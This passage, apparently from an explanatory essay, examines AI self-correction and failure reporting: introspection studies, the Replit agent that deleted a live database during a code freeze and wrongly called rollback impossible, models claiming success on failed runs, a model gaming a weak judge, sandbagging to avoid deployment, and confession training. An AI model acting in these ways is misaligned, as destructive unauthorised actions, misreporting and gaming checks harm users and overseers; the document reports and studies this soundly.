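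Other studies suggest that a model's default answers understate what it can detect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters showed signs of detecting earlier injections when its prompt supplied suitable context. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little fine-tuning taught models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts they hadn't been trained on. The fine-tuning may have created this ability rather than revealed it, and detecting an injected concept falls far short of knowing why a calculation went wrong.

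*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found signs of a stored intention in open-weight models. After post-training, a model given an open-ended request had largely settled on a topic before writing its first token. If the researchers started the reply on a different topic, the model's predictions became less certain. The models could also state that someone else had written part of their reply, but they did so through a different mechanism, which became active only just before they had to give a verdict. A model's behaviour can therefore reflect a mismatch that it doesn't report.

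Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found the same separation with more natural text. They identified questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and then inserted an argument for the other side into its reply. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text as inserted. With the strongest prompting, it recognised 95% of those placed in its reasoning. In 32% to 40% of trials, it either returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion or recognised the insertion but went along with it.

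This also complicates the experiments with planted errors, which depend on the model treating the inserted text as its own. If the model recognises the text as someone else's, correcting it is more like correcting a user than correcting itself.

### The coding agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it "made a catastrophic error in judgment", "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". It also told him that the data could not be restored.

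These claims need different kinds of evidence:

| The agent's claim | What could settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted live data | The state of the database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| It had no permission | Lemkin's instructions, set against the commands it ran | Consistent with the code freeze, which Masad acknowledged |
| A rollback was impossible | Trying one | False |
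| It panicked | Measurements inside the model before the deletion | A chat or command log can't show this |

The agent could get the first two right by rereading its conversation and the output of its commands, without access to its internal states.

The agent's claim about the rollback was wrong, and it too concerned something other than the agent's internal states. LatestLY quotes a post in which Lemkin said that the agent had called a rollback impossible and that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit's documentation said that a rollback also reverses database changes, though it described this as a feature of the development environment. A user who trusted the agent because it had just confessed so frankly might have given up on data that could be recovered.

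Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the claim or not known about the recovery options. We can't tell which from the chat alone. People who call the claim a lie assume that the agent had the right information and wrote something else, so they are also making a claim about a hidden process.

"Panicked" is the hardest claim to support. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in reply to an angry user, and people who explain a rash act often blame panic. Anthropic found a feature for panic in Claude Opus 4.6, but it was also active in much reasoning that expressed no distress. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that such a feature was active in Replit's agent just before the deletion, that it contributed to the command, and, separately, that it contributed to the later report. Without that evidence, "I panicked" is no better supported than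 the remark about a demon in the triangle transcript.

Replit's response didn't depend on the agent's explanation. Masad announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures would limit the damage from another deletion, whatever caused the first one.

### Do agents report failed work accurately?

The Replit agent admitted the deletion, but one famous case doesn't show how often agents admit failures. Claude Mythos Preview apologised in one case, after 847 attempts with a broken tool, but in another it confidently presented a wrong proof of an inequality that couldn't be proved.

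Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding tasks and asked whether they had done the work. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful runs than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successes. The question was about authorship, so the answers don't measure honesty about failure, but they suggest that a model's claim of responsibility can depend on how well the task went.

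To measure accuracy, an evaluator would need a check that doesn't rely on the agent, such as running the finished code. The evaluator could then calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the agent's reports. The evaluator would need to score the stated causes separately, since an agent could admit every failure and explain none correctly.

### Which parts of a failure report to trust

A model's claim that something is wrong, or about where the error is, deserves trust once someone has checked it against the text, file or database. An unchecked claim is as reliable as the model's record on similar tasks, including how often it has reported errors that didn't exist. The same applies to claims about what can be repaired, as the Replit rollback shows.

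Some of the reasons a model gives concern things outside it, and users can test these without seeing its activations. Suppose an agent blames a wrong total on a file that was cut off halfway. The user can run the task ten times with the shortened file and ten times with the whole one. If the agent fails eight times with the shortened file and once with the whole one, the missing half was probably the cause.

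This test doesn't show that the agent introspected. It may have guessed, as an experienced programmer would, that missing data caused the wrong total because they often do. A correct guess is just as useful for fixing the task. The difference matters when nobody can run the test, because a guess based on common causes will be wrong when the cause is unusual.

Reasons that mention only a hidden process, such as "I rushed" or "I panicked", deserve the least trust. Researchers can test them if they know the real cause, ideally because they created it, and can change it to see whether the explanation changes too. Lindsey did this for the claim that a word was an accident, and even there the model invented its further explanation. Training may not help much. A grader can reward a model for admitting a fault that is visible in the transcript, as in confession training, but cannot check "I panicked"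 against it.

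## How to score an answer that comments on itself

Suppose a user asks for the cost of three £12 tickets and tells the model to give only a number. The model replies, "46. Wait, that's wrong. 36." This is right if the grader marks the last answer and wrong if the grader marks the first. A grader who checks the whole text will find that the response contains the right number but doesn't follow the instruction. Evaluators use all three rules, and few state how they treat an answer the model has taken back.

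### Last answer, first answer or whole text

Maths tests often score only the answer that the model puts in a marked place. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models and had them write the answer to each school maths problem between two "###" markers. Under this rule, a model can make and withdraw any number of attempts before the marked answer without affecting its score. In the triangle transcript, the answer is therefore 48, no matter how many times the working gives 24.

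Scoring a response by its opening is less common, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much it can affect the result. Moon tested whether open models decline questions they are likely to get wrong. For one score, a language model read each whole reply and decided whether it declined the question. For another, a program looked for a refusal phrase in the first sentence. With one version of OLMo 3, the two scores differed by 0.309 on a scale from −3 to 1, and 0.273 of that came from the different ways of counting refusals.

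Moon also checked 60 replies that the language model and a program using the first-sentence rule had graded differently. The checked labels matched the language model's grade on 52 and the program's on 6. A first-sentence rule is even less suitable for self-correction, because a model can only comment on an attempt after making it.

Whole-text checks come from tests of whether models follow instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required ending. Its *strict* check runs on the complete response. Its *loose* check also runs on altered copies, for instance without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text, and the response passes if any version does.

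The loose check is meant to allow for lines such as "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps." *IHEval* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, also uses it to allow for short explanations, such as "I'm sorry, but I can only extract verbs from your message". Developers still use both checks, as the report on the Arabic-centred model family *Jais 2* (2026) shows. The IFEval paper warns that the loose check can pass responses that should fail. For example, deleting a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit.

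Self-corrections expose another weakness. Suppose the model puts each part of its ticket answer on a separate line:

- "46", then "36": deleting the first line leaves a single number, so the response passes.
- "46", then "Wait, that's wrong.", then "36": deleting one line from either end leaves two, so the response fails.
- "36", then "Wait, that's wrong.": deleting the last line removes the model's retraction, so the response passes with an answer that the model has taken back.

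The loose check works for remarks around an answer, but it ignores whether the model still stands by what is left.

### Hedged answers and second candidates

Tests of factual knowledge need a way to score responses that name more than one candidate answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions with one right answer each. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is incorrect if it contradicts the right answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged".

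In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst and tentatively adds that van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints grading instructions that also count hedged false statements as incorrect. A more recent version of the instructions, in *Cortex* (2026), counts any answer that "adds a false claim" as incorrect.

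None of these rules mentions a false claim that the model has withdrawn. "Virgil van Dijk. Wait, no, it was Wout Weghorst" contains a contradiction if the grading model reads it literally, but the answering model ends up claiming only the right answer. The grade therefore depends on how the grading model reads it.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) handle this better. Their revised instructions allow a response to mention several candidate answers if it ends by committing to one, and count a response that never commits as not attempted. To find responses that needed clearer rules, they ran the original grader ten times on each response at a high temperature, then read the ones whose grades varied most. Evaluators could use the same method to find self-corrections that their grader marks inconsistently.

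### When withdrawing an answer pays

Most tests don't reward a model for withdrawing an answer that it can't replace. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also gets nothing, but a guess might be right, so a model scores highest by always guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to score the response as follows:

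- a right answer earns 1;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. The paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its formula gives 3. Some school and university entrance exams use similar deductions, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Now let c be the probability that an answer already on the page is right. If the model leaves it there, the expected score is

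c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

Withdrawing the answer scores 0, which is better than the expected score for keeping it whenever c is below t. With t = 0.75, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of (0.60 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6, so the model should withdraw it. At 90%, the expected score is +0.6, so the model should keep it.

A model that has just written "wait" can also offer a new answer. Doing so is the best choice only if the new answer is more likely to be right than the old one and its probability of being right is above t.

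The trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B shows what difference this makes. About 84% of the answers that Gemma flagged were wrong, so a flagged answer had a 16% chance of being right. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. If it replaced every flagged answer, about 0.84 × 0.33 = 28% of the replacements would be right. These are the expected scores for one flagged answer:

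- On an ordinary accuracy test (t = 0), keeping it earns 0.16, replacing it earns 0.28 and withdrawing it earns 0.
- With t = 0.5, keeping it earns −0.68, replacing it earns −0.44 and withdrawing it earns 0.

The accuracy test favours another guess. Any threshold above 0.28 favours "that's wrong, and I don't know the answer".

Models may not respond to a stated threshold in this way. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right.

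Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, a 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues reports that four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that declined everything. A model that withdraws more answers is therefore not necessarily weighing its confidence against the penalty.

Developers can also build the penalty into training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty teaches only one confidence threshold, t = λ/(1 + λ) for a penalty of λ. A penalty of 1 therefore teaches a model to answer when it is more than 50% confident, which may be far too low for medical advice.

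### Seven responses under four rules

The next table applies four rules to the ticket question, where the right answer is 36. The final-answer and first-answer rules give 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The strict format rule gives 1 if the response is a single number, right or wrong. The honesty-adjusted score applies the penalty rule with t = 0.5 to the model's final answer.

| Response | Final answer | First answer | Strict format | Honesty-adjusted score |
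|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once: "36." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then fixed: "46. Wait, 36." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and admitted: "46. That's wrong, but I can't find the right total." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, "corrected" and still wrong: "46. Wait, 38." | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right, then spoiled: "36. Wait, 46." | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong in silence: "46." | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Right in the comment, wrong in the submission: "46. Wait, it's 36. Final answer: 46." | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

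Marking only the final answer gives a model that admits its failure the same 0 as one that doesn't, so the score is a poor guide to which model to trust without supervision. This way of marking is usually fair in an exam, where the examiner wants to know whether the candidate can solve the problem and a crossed-out attempt does no harm.

A finished document needs to be scored by the strict rule. If a model drafts a letter to a customer, a "wait, that's the wrong date" in the second paragraph makes the letter unusable until someone edits it. Likewise, "46. Wait, 36." won't work in a spreadsheet cell that takes a single number. The strict rule also gives full marks for format to a wrong answer that contains no self-correction, so the evaluator has to check the content separately.

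For an agent that carries out tasks, the honesty-adjusted score is the most useful of the four. A person can take over if the agent admits that it couldn't finish a task, but if it falsely reports success, the mistake may spread before anyone finds it. The first attempt can matter too, because an agent that pays the wrong supplier has already sent the money by the time it writes "wait, that's the wrong account."

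The honesty-adjusted column also has a gap. Because it scores only the submitted answer, it gives the same −1 to "46" and to "46. Wait, 38." The second response gets no extra credit, even though the model was right to reject 46 and its change of mind at least warns the user to check the total.

### Judges that respond to the wording

Many evaluators use a language model to grade responses, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. How a comment sounds may affect the scores these *model judges* give.

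Expressions of doubt can lower a model judge's grade, even when the answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Human judges went by correctness regardless of these phrases. But Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form and only 47.8% with expressions of doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B, acceptance fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

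The small judge also accepted fewer wrong answers when they expressed doubt, 12.8% instead of 53.2%. It became much stricter but also somewhat less accurate, as its d′ for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from about 1.56 to 1.08. The large judge became only a little stricter, and its d′ stayed at about 2.1.

Phrases that suggest reflection can make a judge favour the text that follows them. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models as judges choosing between two answers. On one set of comparisons based on human preferences, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer 39% of the time when that answer came first and 93% when it came second. The researchers suspected that the judge treated earlier text as working and later text as the conclusion. When they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers, judges from the DeepSeek family favoured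 the second answer even more.

They call this "superficial reflection bias". A judge with this bias might give the second attempt in "46. Wait, 38." more credit than it deserves. But the experiment put the phrase between two answers, not inside an answer that corrects itself, so the effect on self-corrections is plausible but not established. Judges were also much less sensitive to position on factual questions.

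A convincing reason for a mistake may also earn undeserved credit. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion when the image, question and answer were held fixed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also lists "refinement-aware bias", the possibility that a judge scores an answer differently because the model has refined it.

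Several of these judges are old, and the effect of doubt was weaker in larger judges. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found substantial biases in most of the judges it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges on confident wrong answers paired with hesitant right ones, which is a useful check for anyone who wants models to express doubt.

A simpler check on self-corrections is to have the judge grade the submitted answer twice, once with the comment and once without it. If the grade for correctness changes, the judge is responding to the comment, and the evaluator should show the judge only the answer. Another judge, or a person, can then grade the comment.

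### What each rule teaches

Developers use scores as training rewards, so a grading rule can change the behaviour it measures. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right final answer and 0.2 for each correction. "46. Wait, 36." then earns 1.2, while "36" earns 1. The model can increase its reward by making a mistake on purpose and fixing it. A large progress bonus in SCoRe carries the same danger.

If the grader gives the extra credit for the wording rather than for a repair, the model can earn it without making a mistake. It can write "36. Wait, let me check. Yes, 36." and get the 0.2 for a "wait" that corrects nothing. A safe rule would never score a repaired error higher than an answer that was right the first time.

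Punishing comments causes the opposite problem. If a wrong answer scores 0 and admitting the failure subtracts 0.2, the model scores higher by keeping quiet. This can happen even without a deliberate penalty, because model graders sometimes accept wrong answers. If a grader accepts 5% of the wrong answers that the model presents confidently and none that it disowns, the model averages 0.05 on wrong answers when it keeps quiet and 0 when it admits they are wrong.

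Ignoring admissions isn't reliable either. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reported many of its failures at the number puzzle Countdown. They ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding the model only for solving the puzzle.

The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Ten admitted a larger share than the starting model and ten a smaller share, so whether outcome reward made a model more or less likely to admit failure was largely a matter of chance. The models claimed success in 9% to 28% of their failures, depending on the run.

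The training method can still make admissions less likely, because when an attempt fails, it lowers the probability of all the attempt's tokens, including those that admit the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues exempted the admission's tokens from this reduction, and the rate of admission rose by 19 percentage points on average. In larger follow-ups, the exemption did not reliably make the rate more consistent between runs.

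Another method penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This made admissions much more consistent but lowered the small model's success at the tasks. Whichever method developers choose, they have to measure how often each trained version admits failure, because they can't infer this from its accuracy.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions without rewarding the mistakes themselves. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer:

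1. The model answers the user, and a reward model scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions that it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward that the cheating earned and gets a further reward for admitting it.

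Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect confessions to be honest even when the reward model is easy to fool. Suppose a coding task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest confession can show exactly how the trick works. If the reward model accepts the honest confession more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

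OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences whether or not they had that many words. During training, its accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger one. The weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

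Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports an average of 4.4% for "false negatives", where the model broke an instruction and did not confess. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so it can't be read as a miss rate, the share of bad responses that the model didn't confess to. The miss rate would be 10% if the model broke an instruction in 44% of its responses, but 40% if it did so in only 11%.

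Confessions also have limits as a form of self-correction. The model writes one only when asked, so they are a form of prompted review. They come after the answer and don't repair it, so the customer still gets a letter with the wrong sentence lengths. OpenAI found that most missing confessions came from real confusion, such as when the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake, and rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed.

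The report's fixed form is another limit. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer the evaluators' questions honestly but leave out a problem that nobody asked about. Their method doesn't need a reference answer for whether the model followed its instructions, so developers can use it on almost any task. But if a fault is too subtle for the judge to find, the judge may accept a report that omits it.

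Here too, explaining a failure seems harder than admitting it. On a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly, confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the failures Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly give its reason, which was to avoid a score too high for it to be deployed.

A model can also confess to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. On four of these traits, Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models confessed on at most one. These models hadn't been through OpenAI's training, but the result shows why an evaluator needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of confessions.

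The reward for the confession isn't counted in the reward for the answer, but both rewards change the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to report honestly could therefore affect how well it does its tasks. The paper's method trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### Four scores instead of one

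Confession training separates the reward for the answer from the reward for the comment. Evaluators can do the same with scores, and go further:

- *Task.* Grade the answer that the model finally submits. Give 0 for a withdrawn answer and a penalty for a wrong one.
- *Noticing.* Report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate over all attempts, including those that the model left without comment.
- *Repair.* Report how many of the flagged wrong attempts the model replaced with right ones, and how many flagged right attempts it spoiled.
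- *Cost to the reader.* Count the words in withdrawn attempts and comments, and note whether the reader has to assemble the final answer.

The noticing score gives a model credit for rejecting 46 even if it then writes 38. It also shows when a model writes "wait" after everything. An evaluator should hand-label at least a sample of the comments, because the counts from Jia and Mu's model judge depended heavily on the instructions the judge was given.

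Scoring repair separately from noticing can reveal findings that a single score would hide. Because McKenzie and colleagues measured how often Llama restarted separately from how often its restarts succeeded, they could see that an instruction increased the first rate but not the second. Silent corrections, which were common in the role experiments by Chen and colleagues, should be counted separately under repair.

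Comments on failed attempts give the reader more to read. In the rain haiku example, the withdrawn line and the comment total 26 words, while the finished poem has 16. The reader also has to replace the old last line with the new one. A model could avoid this by writing out the corrected haiku in full at the end.

An invented comparison shows how the four scores work together. Two models each answer 100 questions:

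- The silent model gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and never comments.
- The commenting model gets 70 right and 30 wrong at first. It flags 20 of the wrong answers, of which it repairs 12, withdraws 5 and replaces 3 with another wrong answer. It also flags 4 right answers and spoils 2 of them.

Both models finish with 80 right answers, so they tie on final accuracy. But the commenting model leaves only 15 wrong answers in place. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores 65 and the silent model scores 60. With a penalty of 3, the scores are 35 and 20.

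The commenting model has a hit rate of 67%, a false-alarm rate of 6% and a repair rate of 60%. It would be the better choice when a wrong answer does real damage. For documents that go out unedited, the silent model is better in one respect, because it gives 80 right answers without a comment and the commenting model gives 66. However, the silent model's 20 wrong answers also go out unmarked.

### The case for a single number

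People who choose between models often want one number, with good reason. Few have time to weigh four scores, and a company can advertise whichever of the four looks best. Separate scores also don't settle which model is better.

But a single number contains a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. SimpleQA's results from 2024 show how much depends on it:

- GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong.
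- Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong.
- Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong.

GPT-4o is far ahead on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −22.6 per 100 questions, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −7.2 and Claude 3 Haiku at −14.5. Haiku beats GPT-4o because it declined three quarters of the questions. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than all three.

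Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. They note that a model whose performance is below 50% gains on this score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, even where a wrong answer would be harmful.

A single score makes sense once someone has decided what it is for. A hospital could set a high penalty for wrong answers, while a quiz app could set none. Evaluators can publish one headline score for each use, state the penalty, and list the separate scores beside it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, does something similar on one of its tests, using accuracy as the main measure but also reporting how often models decline, how accurate they are when they answer, and an F-score.

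With the separate figures, users can work out the ranking for their own purpose. If p is the penalty for a wrong answer, GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if

38.2 − 60.8p > 28.9 − 36.1p

which holds when p is below about 0.38. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 27%, so a user who would rather have no answer than one with a 27% chance of being right should prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
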